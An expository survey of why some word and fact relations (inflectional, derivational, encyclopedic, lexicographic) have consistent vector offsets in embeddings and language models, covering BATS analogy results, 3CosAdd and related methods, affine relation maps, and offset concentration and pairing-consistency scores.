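# Why some word and fact relations have a consistent vector offset and others do not

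## What does it mean for a relation to have a consistent offset?

Programs that work with language represent words as vectors, which are lists of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Each vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. They learn these numbers from large amounts of text, and words that occur in similar contexts end up close together.

Subtracting the vector for *apple* from the vector for *apples* gives an offset that leads from the singular to the plural. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) noticed that the offset from *car* to *cars* was almost the same, and they found similar regularities for verb forms and some relations of meaning. But the offset from a person to that person's occupation, or from a word to its synonym, varies a good deal from one pair to the next.

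### Relations and their four types

A relation is a set of ordered pairs whose members are connected in the same way. For example, the relation between countries and their capitals includes the pairs (France, Paris) and (China, Beijing). The first member of a pair is the subject and the second is the object. This scheme covers facts as well as words. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) breaks "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" into the subject Miles Davis, the relation *plays the instrument* and the object trumpet.

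The Google analogy test set of 2013, a standard collection of such pairs, takes more than half of its non-grammatical questions from countries and their capitals. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built the more balanced Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) because earlier test sets relied heavily on a few kinds of relation. BATS has 40 relations, ten from each of four types, with 50 pairs per relation.

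| Type | What it links | Two examples from BATS |
|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | grammatical forms of one word | student → students; follow → followed |
| Derivational | a word and a new word built from it | argue → argument; life → lifeless |
| Encyclopedic | things connected by knowledge of the world | Lincoln → president; dog → bark |
| Lexicographic | meanings, as a dictionary relates them | sofa → couch; car → engine |

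The lexicographic type includes synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (a cat is a kind of feline) and meronyms (an engine is part of a car). Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, BATS lists *actor* and *actress* as an encyclopedic pair, though the second word is formed by adding a suffix to the first.

### Three kinds of space

The offset of a pair is the object's vector minus the subject's vector, where both vectors come from the same space. Researchers have looked for consistent offsets in three different kinds of space, and a result from one may not hold in another.

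Static word embeddings give each word the same vector in every sentence, so "bank" has one vector for both river banks and savings banks. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues made static embeddings by training a small network to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news, then using its input weights as the word vectors. Word2vec and GloVe, the methods used in most later work on analogies, also produce static embeddings.

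A large language model has a second set of fixed vectors at its output end. The model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the probability of token y after text x as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀ γ(y))

λ(x) is the vector the model computes from the text so far, and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y. The more closely the two align, the more likely the model is to predict y. Since every token has exactly one unembedding vector, an offset such as γ("queen") − γ("king") is as easy to compute as in a static embedding. But a word has its own unembedding vector only if it is a single token, so Park and colleagues could use only the BATS words that LLaMA-2 keeps as one token.

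Then there are hidden states, the vectors that a language model builds up while it reads. Each token starts out with an embedding, and every layer of the model adds something to it. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, give the step for GPT-J, an open model from 2021:

xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

The vector xˡ is the token's hidden state at layer l. The term aˡ comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens, and mˡ comes from a small feed-forward network. A hidden state therefore depends on the layer and on the surrounding text, so the same name has different hidden states in different sentences.

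For a relation, researchers usually take the subject's vector from a middle layer, at the subject's last token ("Needle" in "The Space Needle"). They take the object's vector from the final layer, at the position where the model is about to produce the object. It is not obvious whether the two vectors lie in the same space. Subtracting one from the other is possible because they have the same number of entries and each layer adds to a running total instead of starting afresh, but treating the result as an offset is still an assumption. More generally, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim that a model represents something linearly is well defined only for a stated model, location in the model, feature and dataset.

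### From France to Paris, and from China to Beijing

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so the cosine depends only on their directions. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

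The standard analogy rule combines this measure with an offset. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, named it 3CosAdd. Given one complete pair (s₁, o₁) and a new subject s₂, the answer is

argmax over x of cos(x, s₂ + o₁ − s₁), with x not equal to s₁, o₁ or s₂

If the complete pair is France and Paris and the new subject is China, the offset is Paris − France. Adding it to China gives a point that almost certainly doesn't match any word's vector exactly, so one searches the whole vocabulary for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with that point. If that word is Beijing, the answer counts as correct. China, Beijing, Paris and France then roughly form a parallelogram, which psychologists have long used as a model of analogy. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh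 and colleagues (2026) found that language models' completions of analogies fit the parallelogram better than people's do.

The ban on the three question words strongly affects the results. When Linzen (2016) lifted it in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was the new subject itself in 93% of cases, so the rule would usually have returned "China".

A correct answer is also weaker evidence for parallel offsets than one would think. Levy and Goldberg showed that, for vectors of length 1, 3CosAdd picks the same word as this sum:

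cos(x, China) − cos(x, France) + cos(x, Paris)

The rule can return Beijing simply because Beijing is very similar to China. In Linzen's example, *scream* and *screaming* are so close together that a short offset in the wrong direction may still lead to the right word. Similarity can also produce a wrong answer. When Levy and Goldberg looked for the word that is to Baghdad as England is to London, the rule returned Mosul, an Iraqi city, instead of Iraq, because Mosul's similarity to Baghdad (0.755, against 0.631 for Iraq) outweighed the other terms.

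Levy and Goldberg also tested direction alone, picking the x that maximizes cos(x − China, Paris − France). Accuracy fell from 54% to 9% on one standard test set and from 63% to 15% on another, because too many words lie in roughly the right direction but far away. From *king*, for example, the male-to-female direction leads to feminine words unrelated to royalty. 3CosAdd accuracy therefore reflects closeness as well as direction. Most studies still report it, and it differs sharply by type of relation. The Association for Computational Linguistics' results page, *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, lists GloVe accuracy as 59.9% on inflectional BATS questions and 10.9% on lexicographic ones.

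### Parallel and scattered offsets, with numbers

Offset consistency is how close to parallel the offsets of a relation's pairs are. It can be measured without analogy questions by averaging the cosine between every two offsets. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) use this average as one of their two scores in *Analogies minus analogy test*. They also explain that if the offsets were perfectly parallel, France and Paris would differ only along the same dimension as China and Beijing.

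Two invented relations in two dimensions show the calculation. Both have the same three subject points, so only their offsets differ.

| Pair | Subject | Object | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| student → students | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| car → cars | (1, 2) | (5, 4) | (4, 2) |
| wife → wives | (2, 1) | (5, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Lincoln → president | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Mozart → composer | (1, 2) | (0, 4) | (−1, 2) |
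| Plato → philosopher | (2, 1) | (5, 0) | (3, −1) |

The dot product of the *student* and *car* offsets is 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10, and the product of their lengths is √5 × √20 = 10. Their cosine is therefore 1, which means they are parallel, though one is twice as long as the other. The *wife* offset points in a slightly different direction and has a cosine of 0.99 with each of the others. The mean cosine for the plural relation is therefore 0.99.

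The occupation offsets, by contrast, point in different directions. Lincoln's and Mozart's are perpendicular (cosine 0), Lincoln's and Plato's have a cosine of 0.71, and Mozart's and Plato's have a cosine of −0.71, so the mean cosine is 0.

Real embedding spaces have hundreds of dimensions, which changes what counts as a high cosine. Two random directions in 300 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically within about 0.06 of zero. Scattered offsets therefore give cosines clustered near zero instead of the swings in the toy example, and a mean of 0.2 or 0.3, which looks poor next to 0.99, may be well above chance. Fournier and colleagues also warn against relying on two-dimensional drawings. In word2vec, the offsets are about as long as the word vectors, even though subject and object are similar, and a two-dimensional drawing can hardly show both at once.

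Park and colleagues point out that one can transform all the unembedding vectors with any invertible matrix and, by correcting the context vectors to match, leave every probability the model gives unchanged. Training therefore does not determine the angles between the offsets of unembedding vectors. Stretching the horizontal axis of the toy example tenfold, for instance, changes the cosine between Lincoln's and Mozart's offsets from 0 to −0.97. The offsets of *student* and *car* remain exactly parallel, since no invertible matrix can change that. Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product with one that accounts for how the unembedding vectors spread out across the vocabulary, so a cosine from their work is not directly comparable with one from word2vec.

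### One vector or one matrix

A translation is a model of a relation that adds the same vector b to every subject:

o = s + b

The natural estimate of b is the mean offset over some known pairs, as in Hernandez and colleagues' work. Strictly, a translation needs offsets of equal length and direction. Adding the mean offset of the toy plurals, (3, 1.33), to *student* gives (4, 2.33), but *students* is at (3, 2). This error has little effect on a cosine search, because the two points lie in almost the same direction from the origin (cosine 0.998).

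An affine map multiplies the subject by a matrix before it adds a vector:

o = Ws + b

If a vector has d entries, W is a table of d × d numbers, and it can rotate, stretch or flatten the space. When subject and object lie in one space, subtracting s from both sides gives the offset that the map implies:

o − s = (W − I)s + b

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. If W equals I, the first term vanishes and the affine map is a translation. Otherwise the offset can vary with the subject. The relation uses the same W and b for every subject, including Lincoln, Mozart and Plato, so any variation in the offset comes from s.

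In the toy occupation example, let W have the rows (2, −3) and (−2, 2), and let b be (4, 2). Then W − I has the rows (1, −3) and (−2, 1). For Mozart at (1, 2), the offset is (1 − 6 + 4, −2 + 2 + 2) = (−1, 2), as in the table. The same W and b give (2, 1) for Lincoln and (3, −1) for Plato. A single affine map therefore reproduces all three offsets, even though their mean cosine is zero.

An affine map has so many adjustable numbers that a good fit to known pairs is almost worthless as evidence. In two dimensions, an affine map can fit any three pairs perfectly, as long as the subjects do not lie on one line. For vectors of 4,096 entries, an affine map has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers and a translation has 4,096, while BATS offers 50 pairs per relation. The useful test is whether the map finds the right object for subjects that were not used to estimate it.

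By this formula, the offsets of two subjects s₁ and s₂ differ by (W − I)(s₁ − s₂). If W does not change the differences between a relation's subjects, their offsets are equal even if W is not the identity. So offset consistency depends partly on which subjects a test includes.

Both ideas predate large language models. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000; journal version 2001) represented concepts as vectors and relations as matrices. The constant offset is another form of the psychologists' parallelogram, and Mikolov and colleagues showed in 2013 that it appears in word vectors learned from text.

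A relation can hold without exception and still have no consistent offset. In an example from Paccanaro and Hinton, the digits 0 to 9 are evenly spaced around a circle and the relation is "add 3", starting again from 0 after 9. A rotation by 108 degrees maps every digit to the correct answer, including 4 → 7 and 9 → 2, but the offsets for those two pairs point in opposite directions. The ten offsets add up to zero, their mean pairwise cosine is −0.11, and the best translation is b = 0, which leaves each digit where it was.

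Their matrices had no added vector b. Hernandez and colleagues added one but kept the name linear relational embedding (LRE), so in work on language models an LRE is an affine map that approximates how the model gets from subject to object. Even with b, the accuracy of this approximation depends heavily on the relation. For the model OLMo-3-7B, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports that an LRE agrees with the model's own prediction 87.5% of the time for country and capital, and 7.5% for person and father.

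## How much does analogy accuracy differ between relation types?

Gladkova and colleagues trained GloVe on about five billion words of English and tested it with 3CosAdd. Accuracy was 80.4% on the Google test set but only 28.5% on BATS. Both tests used the same vectors and the same rule, so the gap comes from the questions.

### One relation behind most of the semantic questions

The Google set has 19,544 questions on 14 relations. Each question combines two pairs from the same relation, so a relation with more pairs gets many more questions. Two of the relations match countries with their capitals, one for well-known countries and one for the whole world, and together they make up 56.72% of the semantic questions. A model's accuracy on capitals therefore largely determines its semantic score. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) found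 that GloVe's accuracy was 79.6% over all questions, but 67.8% when every relation counted equally.

Few researchers published results for individual relations. Levy and Goldberg did, and their accuracy ranged from 10.53% for countries and currencies to 99.41% for the capitals of well-known countries. They got these results with count-based vectors, which have one entry for each context a word can occur in, and 3CosMul, a variant of 3CosAdd that multiplies and divides the similarities instead of adding and subtracting them. With their word2vec vectors, accuracy ranged from 14.55% to 90.51% on the same two relations.

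Their breakdown already suggested that analogies are less accurate for derivation than for inflection. The syntactic questions in the Google set include two derivational relations, adjective → adverb and pairs like *ethical* → *unethical*, alongside plurals and verb forms. Word2vec vectors scored 24.29% and 37.07% on these two relations but 86.11% on comparatives such as *big* → *bigger*, a difference hidden by the average over all syntactic questions.

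### The design of BATS

BATS gives every relation the same weight, since all 40 have 50 pairs. Gladkova and colleagues count 2,480 questions per relation and 99,200 in all. (Combining each pair with the 49 others gives 2,450, the figure that Gromann, Gonçalo Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *MultiLexBATS*, use. That would make 98,000.)

A word with two uses can make an analogy question ambiguous. *Walks*, for example, is both a verb form and a plural noun. For the inflectional and derivational relations, Gladkova and colleagues therefore excluded every word that WordNet, a large lexical database, lists under more than one part of speech, and then took the 50 most frequent pairs. They could not be as strict with the encyclopedic and lexicographic relations, because WordNet also lists *dog* and *cat* as verbs, and a list of animals without such words would consist mostly of rare ones like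 *aardvark*. For these relations, they removed only clearly ambiguous items, such as the name of the prophet Muhammad, which many other people share.

This difference can't be the main reason the semantic relations score lower, because the derivational relations went through the same filter as the inflectional ones but scored about as badly as the lexicographic ones.

BATS also accepts multiple correct answers, such as both *mammal* and *canine* as hypernyms of *dog*. This should make the semantic questions easier, but Gromann and colleagues found many flaws in the answer lists when they translated the lexicographic part into 15 languages. The English lists give *lemon* as a kind of garden truck (an old term for market vegetables) and include *picture* → *book*, apparently because a program had split "picture book" in two.

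### From 0% to 77%

Besides GloVe, Gladkova and colleagues tested a model that counts how often words occur near each other, then compresses the table of counts into fewer dimensions by singular value decomposition (SVD). Their best version used 1,000 dimensions and a window of three words, and it averaged 22.1% accuracy on BATS. The same relations were easy or hard for both models, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to GloVe's training. The table shows part of the SVD model's results.

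| Type | Relation | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | regular plurals | student → students | 71 |
| Inflectional | past tense | follow → followed | 32 |
| Inflectional | participle to third person | following → follows | 20 |
| Derivational | re- + verb | create → recreate | 24 |
| Derivational | verb + -er | provide → provider | 2 |
| Derivational | noun + -less | life → lifeless | 0 |
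| Encyclopedic | capitals | Athens → Greece | 77 |
| Encyclopedic | occupations | Lincoln → president | 15 |
| Encyclopedic | animal shelters | fox → den | 0 |
| Lexicographic | binary antonyms | up → down | 33 |
| Lexicographic | exact synonyms | sofa → couch | 16 |
| Lexicographic | member meronyms | player → team | 0 |

Encyclopedic relations have both the highest score and one of the lowest. Without capitals, the other nine average about 13%, not far above the derivational and lexicographic relations. Binary antonyms score higher than four of the ten inflectional relations. The four types account for a little under half of the variance across all 40 scores, and most of that comes from the difference between inflectional relations and the other three types. A relation's type is therefore useful only as a first guess at its accuracy.

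Some of the variation comes from how the vectors were made. Accuracy for a person's nationality was 19% with a window of two words and 3% with a window of four, while regular plurals stayed between 58% and 71% at every window size tried. Adding dimensions raised accuracy for about half of the relations and lowered it for many of the others. Neither window size nor the number of dimensions consistently favored one type of relation. Word frequency also matters. The words in the -less relation are rare, which may be why it scored 0%. But the -er relation scored 2% and the male–female relation (*actor* → *actress*) scored 25%, although their words are about equally common.

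### Synonyms and antonyms in two languages

Köper, Scheible and Schulte im Walde had also found poor lexicographic scores a year earlier, in *Multilingual Reliability and “Semantic” Structure of Continuous Word Spaces* (2015). They compared English and German word2vec vectors, each set trained on about 7.9 billion words of web text. For antonyms, synonyms and hypernyms, they took word pairs from existing collections, in which online workers had supplied a related word for each given word. They kept the pairs that at least four out of ten workers had named, and solved the resulting analogies with 3CosMul.

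| Relation | English (%) | German (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 92.4 | 73.8 |
| Comparatives | 95.4 | 69.8 |
| Present participles | 77.6 | 15.4 |
| Adjective antonyms | 11.6 | 4.2 |
| Noun synonyms | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Noun antonyms | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| Noun hypernyms | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Parts of things did worst. On a separate English set of meronyms, accuracy was 0.0%.

Some of the questions were hard for people too, such as one that pairs *screech* and *whisper* with *ink* and *erase*. But the same English vectors did contain a good deal of information about synonyms, and scored 96.2% on 80 multiple-choice questions from an English language exam that ask for the closest of four words. Closeness is enough to pick a synonym from four candidates, but finding one in the whole vocabulary requires an offset to separate synonyms from all the other close words, which it mostly failed to do. Given the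 opposites *manual* → *automatic* and the new word *unknown*, the answer was *undetermined* instead of *known*.

The German column also shows that inflection isn't easy in every language. German adjectives take different endings for case, gender and number, so *faster* has several translations and the search can return more wrong forms. Drozd and colleagues found a similar difficulty with Russian noun cases, where 3CosAdd reached 18.0% accuracy with an SVD model and 28.1% with GloVe.

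### Relations that 3CosAdd misses

When 3CosAdd gives a wrong answer, the vectors may not encode the relation, or the one example pair may represent it poorly. For example, *queen* is also the name of a band, so the offset from *king* to *queen* contains more than gender. Drozd and colleagues tried two methods that learn from many pairs at once.

3CosAvg adds the mean offset of the known pairs to the new subject. In other words, it is a translation in the sense of the previous section, followed by a search for the nearest word. LRCos uses no offset at all. For capitals, it works like this:

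1. Train a classifier (logistic regression) to tell the relation's objects, such as Tokyo and Beijing, from its subjects and from random words. The classifier then gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of being a capital.
2. Multiply this probability by the word's cosine similarity to the new subject, say France.
3. Return the word with the highest product.

Drozd and colleagues held out two of the 50 pairs at a time and learned from the other 48. These are their BATS results for vectors from Skip-Gram, one of the two word2vec training methods:

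| Type | 3CosAdd (%) | 3CosAvg (%) | LRCos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 61.0 | 69.8 | 87.2 |
| Derivational | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
| Encyclopedic | 26.5 | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Lexicographic | 9.1 | 9.6 | 15.4 |

Averaging the offsets helped by nine points at most and left the order of the types unchanged. If noisy example pairs had been the main problem, 3CosAvg should have done much better. (With GloVe it did gain 13 points on encyclopedic relations, from 31.5% to 44.8%, and beat LRCos there.)

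In the derivational row, LRCos finds many derived words that adding an offset doesn't retrieve, so the vectors evidently hold enough information to pick them out. Drozd and colleagues conclude that a low 3CosAdd score does not prove that an embedding lacks a relation, which seems right. But a high LRCos score is no evidence of a shared offset, because the method would work just as well if every pair's offset pointed in a different direction, as long as the objects formed a recognizable group and each lay near its own subject.

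This also suggests why LRCos gains so little on lexicographic relations. Its classifier can learn a coherent class, such as words ending in -ness or capital cities, but the synonyms in BATS (*cry*, *automobile*, *faithful*) have nothing in common that it could learn.

Drozd and colleagues also manually examined the wrong answers for four relations, using an SVD model. For occupations, 3CosAdd was right 10.6% of the time and LRCos 52.0%. 3CosAdd typically answered a question about Bach with another composer instead of the word *composer*. Haydn and Schubert are Bach's nearest neighbors in that model, and adding the offset wasn't enough to rank *composer* above them. For groups and their members, 3CosAdd tended to return a plural, such as *birds* instead of *flock*. Words with several meanings also caused errors. For example, given *lion* → *pride* and the new subject *bird*, 3CosAdd returned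 *ambition*.

### Embeddings from large language models

Relation types rank differently by accuracy in newer embeddings. Freestone and Karmaker Santu (2024), in *Word Embeddings Revisited*, ran BATS on vectors from three large models: two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's ADA-002 and Google's PaLM-Gecko, and the text generator LLaMA2-7B. They gave each model single words without context and searched about 80,000 words for each answer. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, added more models, including older static embeddings. All scores below are for 3CosAdd.

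| Embedding | Inflectional (%) | Derivational (%) | Encyclopedic (%) | Lexicographic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 77.5 | 31.9 | 13.7 | 6.2 |
| GloVe | 72.0 | 35.1 | 26.2 | 6.0 |
| ADA-002 | 76.1 | 67.7 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| PaLM-Gecko | 74.3 | 60.9 | 11.8 | 12.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 23.0 | 27.1 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 7.9 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

On inflection, ADA-002 and PaLM-Gecko are no better than word2vec from 2013. On derivation, they score about twice as high as word2vec, and almost as high as they do on inflection. One plausible reason is that they split long words into pieces, and words with the same suffix often share a piece. Word2vec treats *argue* and *argument* as unrelated symbols and has to learn the connection from context alone. On encyclopedic relations, GloVe still does better than ADA-002 and PaLM-Gecko.

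The rows for static embeddings are not quite comparable with the rest. The word2vec and GloVe vocabularies included only about 50,000 and 60,000 of the 80,000 words, so their searches had fewer wrong candidates. Search size may also partly explain why GloVe scores 35.1% on derivation here but 10.2% in the test by Drozd and colleagues, whose vocabulary had about 300,000 words. The two GloVe models also differ in their training.

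LLaMA3 scored below 10% on every relation type, as did three other open models, Mistral, OLMo and OpenELM. These scores are weak evidence that the models lack a consistent offset for plurals, because Mahajan and colleagues took their vectors from the final layer after the model had read one isolated word. The final layer of a text generator is trained to predict what comes next, so its hidden state may not be a good summary of the word the model has just read. The paper's claim that large language models do better on analogies is based on ADA-002 and PaLM-Gecko.

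The method also affects accuracy with the newer vectors, but LRCos does not always do better than 3CosAdd. Switching from 3CosAdd to LRCos raised PaLM-Gecko's accuracy on encyclopedic relations from 11.8% to 40.4%, so the vectors contain far more of this knowledge than 3CosAdd retrieves. With ADA-002, LRCos raised encyclopedic accuracy from 11.5% to 28.0%, but lowered inflectional accuracy from 76.1% to 60.6% and derivational accuracy from 67.7% to 48.2%.

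### BATS in other languages, and with more pairs

Mickus, Calò and colleagues, in *„Mann“ is to “Donna” as「国王」is to « Reine »*, adapted all 40 relations to Dutch, French, German, Italian, Mandarin and Spanish. Friðriksdóttir, Daníelsson and colleagues (2022) made an Icelandic version in *IceBATS*. Mickus, Calò and colleagues also gave their questions to people, who found some relations harder than others too, so a low score may be partly due to a relation being hard to recognize from one example.

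Gromann and colleagues tested multilingual BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, with prompts instead of vector arithmetic. Each prompt gave five complete analogies written as sentences, followed by one with the last word missing. In English, the model got 85% of animal hypernyms and 89% of other hypernyms right, but no more than 20% on any of the other eight lexicographic relations, including 9% on binary antonyms. The pattern was the same in German, Spanish, French and Italian. With offsets, the SVD model had scored 10% and 4% on the two hypernym relations, and binary antonyms had been its best lexicographic relation.

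So there is no fixed order of difficulty even among dictionary relations. I'd be careful with the hypernym scores, however.

 A general word such as *animal* is a correct answer for many subjects at once, so a model can score well by repeating it.

In the latest extension of BATS, *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) added 50 pairs by hand to every relation and used a different measure. They joined each pair's two vectors end to end and looked for a matrix that maps correct pairs to zero and every incorrect pair to a vector of length at least 1. The error is the average length of the correct pairs after this mapping. For GloVe and two newer models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, it was 0 on inflectional and derivational relations, between 0.45 and 0.47 on encyclopedic ones, and between 0.81 and 0.92 on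 lexicographic ones.

The zero errors are weaker evidence than they appear because the matrix was fitted and scored on the same pairs. With about 100 subjects and vectors of 300 or more entries, a matrix that fits a one-to-one relation almost always exists, even if the objects are shuffled at random. The higher errors therefore mainly reflect the number of correct objects per subject, since many encyclopedic and lexicographic subjects have several.

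### What accuracy cannot show

Some analogy questions can be answered correctly without the offset. Freestone and Karmaker Santu included a baseline that returns the nearest neighbor of one of the question words. With ADA-002, it scored 9.0% on lexicographic relations, against 9.7% for 3CosAdd, so the offset added almost nothing there. On inflectional relations, the baseline scored 27.6% and 3CosAdd scored 76.1%. The baseline can do much better on a single relation. For the plurals in the Google set, Linzen found that the new subject's nearest neighbor was the right answer 70% of the time.

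Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret, because a near miss counts the same as a complete failure. When Köper and colleagues accepted the right word anywhere among the ten nearest, accuracy on English noun synonyms rose from 4.3% to 29.1%, while accuracy on meronyms rose only from 0.0% to 0.6%. Even nearly parallel offsets can lead to the wrong word if another word is slightly closer to the predicted point. Determining whether a relation's offsets are parallel therefore requires comparing them directly, not just measuring accuracy.

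## Are the offsets themselves less parallel for some relations?

In word2vec, offsets are less parallel for lexicographic relations than for inflectional ones. The average cosine between two offsets from the same relation is about 0.03 for lexicographic relations and about 0.30 for inflectional relations. Fournier and colleagues got these figures by comparing the offsets directly, after working out how much of an analogy score depends on the offsets.

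### What an analogy score measures

Let δ₁ be the offset of the known pair, o₁ − s₁, and δ₂ the offset of the pair to complete, o₂ − s₂. 3CosAdd compares every word with the point s₂ + δ₁. For the correct answer o₂, the top of the cosine fraction is

(s₂ + δ₁) · o₂ = s₂ · o₂ + δ₁ · δ₂ + δ₁ · s₂

If France and Paris are the known pair, the first term is the similarity between China and Beijing. The second is the similarity between the France–Paris and China–Beijing offsets, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The third compares the France–Paris offset with China and is the same for every possible answer.

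For each BATS relation, Fournier and colleagues averaged each term over the relation's questions. The average offset term was always positive, but almost always smaller than the average similarity between subject and object.

Offsets in word2vec point in different directions, but they are about as long as the word vectors themselves, so short offsets don't explain the result in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*. In that paper, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) let the search return the question words and found that it usually returned the new subject. They took this as a sign that adding the offset hardly moves the subject.

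The same algebra shows how parallel two offsets must be for the correct answer to win without the ban on question words. For word vectors of length 1, the correct answer beats the subject only if

δ₁ · δ₂ > 1 − s₂ · o₂

The squared length of an offset between two such vectors is 2(1 − s · o). If both pairs are equally similar, their offsets have the same length, and the condition becomes cos(δ₁, δ₂) > 0.5 regardless of that length. Offsets with an average cosine of 0.30 will usually fail this condition, which is consistent with Linzen's finding that an unrestricted search nearly always returns the subject.

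Linzen also showed that closeness helps some relations far more than others. For plurals, even moving in the opposite direction from the offset found the right word 45% of the time. The offset from Greece to Athens is exactly the negative of the offset from Athens to Greece, so a relation's offsets are equally parallel in both directions. Yet reversing the questions lowered accuracy from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals and from 69% to 17% for US cities and their states, although a state has several cities and only one counts as correct. Across relations, the changes in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the changes for a baseline that returns the subject's nearest neighbor.

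Accuracy can even rank embeddings in the wrong order. Linzen compared three sets of word2vec vectors that differed only in context window size. The set with the smallest window had the lowest accuracy (53%, against 58% and 60%), but it gave the most evidence of consistent offsets because it beat the nearest-neighbor baseline by the widest margin.

### Concentration and pairing consistency

Fournier and colleagues proposed two scores to replace analogy accuracy. The offset concentration score (OCS) is the mean cosine between the offsets of a relation with N pairs:

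OCS = 1 / (N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(δᵢ, δⱼ)

The pairing consistency score (PCS) compares the true offsets with offsets between wrongly matched words from the same relation:

1. Keep the subjects in place and shuffle the objects, so that France might go with Beijing. No true pair may remain.
2. Compute the cosine between every two true offsets and between every two shuffled offsets.
3. Find the probability that a randomly chosen true cosine is higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one. This is the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a number separates two groups.
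4. Do this for 50 shuffles and take the average.

PCS = 1/50 × Σₖ AUC(true cosines, cosines from shuffle k)

A score of 1 means that every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one, and 0.5 is chance level. The table gives both scores for word2vec, averaged over the ten BATS relations of each type, along with the concentration when the pairs are wrong.

| Type | OCS, true pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | PCS |
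|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivational | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Encyclopedic offsets are more concentrated than derivational ones but less consistent in their pairing. Shuffling which object is paired with which subject removes only about a seventh of their concentration, compared with more than 60% for inflectional relations. Most of the parallelism in encyclopedic relations therefore does not depend on the correct pairing.

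Other embeddings mostly give the same order of types by pairing consistency:

| Embedding | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.623 | 0.550 |
| dict2vec | 0.700 | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.534 |
| Numberbatch | 0.924 | 0.805 | 0.674 | 0.552 |
| BERT tokens | 0.821 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| GPT-2 tokens | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.513 | 0.508 |

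The last two rows use the fixed token vectors that BERT and GPT-2 feed into their first layer. GPT-2 is the exception, because its derivational relations score higher than its inflectional ones. BERT and GPT-2 are the only embeddings in which encyclopedic offsets are less concentrated than derivational ones. Numberbatch, which adds information from a knowledge base to its vectors, has the best score on all four types, but 3CosAdd answers only 36% of inflectional questions correctly with Numberbatch, compared with 69% with word2vec.

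### Countries and capitals as two clouds

The two scores differ for a simple geometric reason. Names of countries occur in similar contexts, so their vectors cluster in one part of the space, and the names of capitals cluster in another. Every offset from a country to a capital runs from the first cluster to the second, so even the offset from France to Beijing is somewhat parallel to the one from France to Paris.

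Let g be the vector from the center of the first cloud to the center of the second. Each offset is g plus a remainder, which depends on where the two words lie within their clouds. Suppose the remainders are twice as long as g and perpendicular to g and to one another. Any two offsets then have a cosine of 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If a capital's place in its cloud is unrelated to its country's place in the other, this holds for wrong pairs as well as true ones. The lengths in this example are invented, but the resulting cosine is close to those in the encyclopedic row for word2vec, which are 0.198 for true pairs and 0.170 for shuffled ones.

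Fournier and colleagues also built artificial relations to see where offset concentration comes from. Concentration was 0 when both the subjects and the objects were random words. It was 0.204 when they paired random subjects with the real objects of an encyclopedic relation, so clustering among the objects alone is enough to produce some concentration. It rose to 0.260, higher than for the real relations, when they paired the subjects of one encyclopedic relation with the objects of another, such as countries with animal sounds.

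This has an awkward consequence for translations. The mean offset of a relation is the mean of its objects minus the mean of its subjects:

b = mean(o) − mean(s)

Shuffling the objects does not change either mean, so the b estimated from France–Beijing and China–Paris is exactly the b estimated from the correct pairs. It describes the difference between countries and capitals and contains no information about which capital belongs to which country. Only the spread of the offsets around b depends on the pairing:

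Σ ‖δᵢ − b‖² = Σ ‖δᵢ‖² − N‖b‖²

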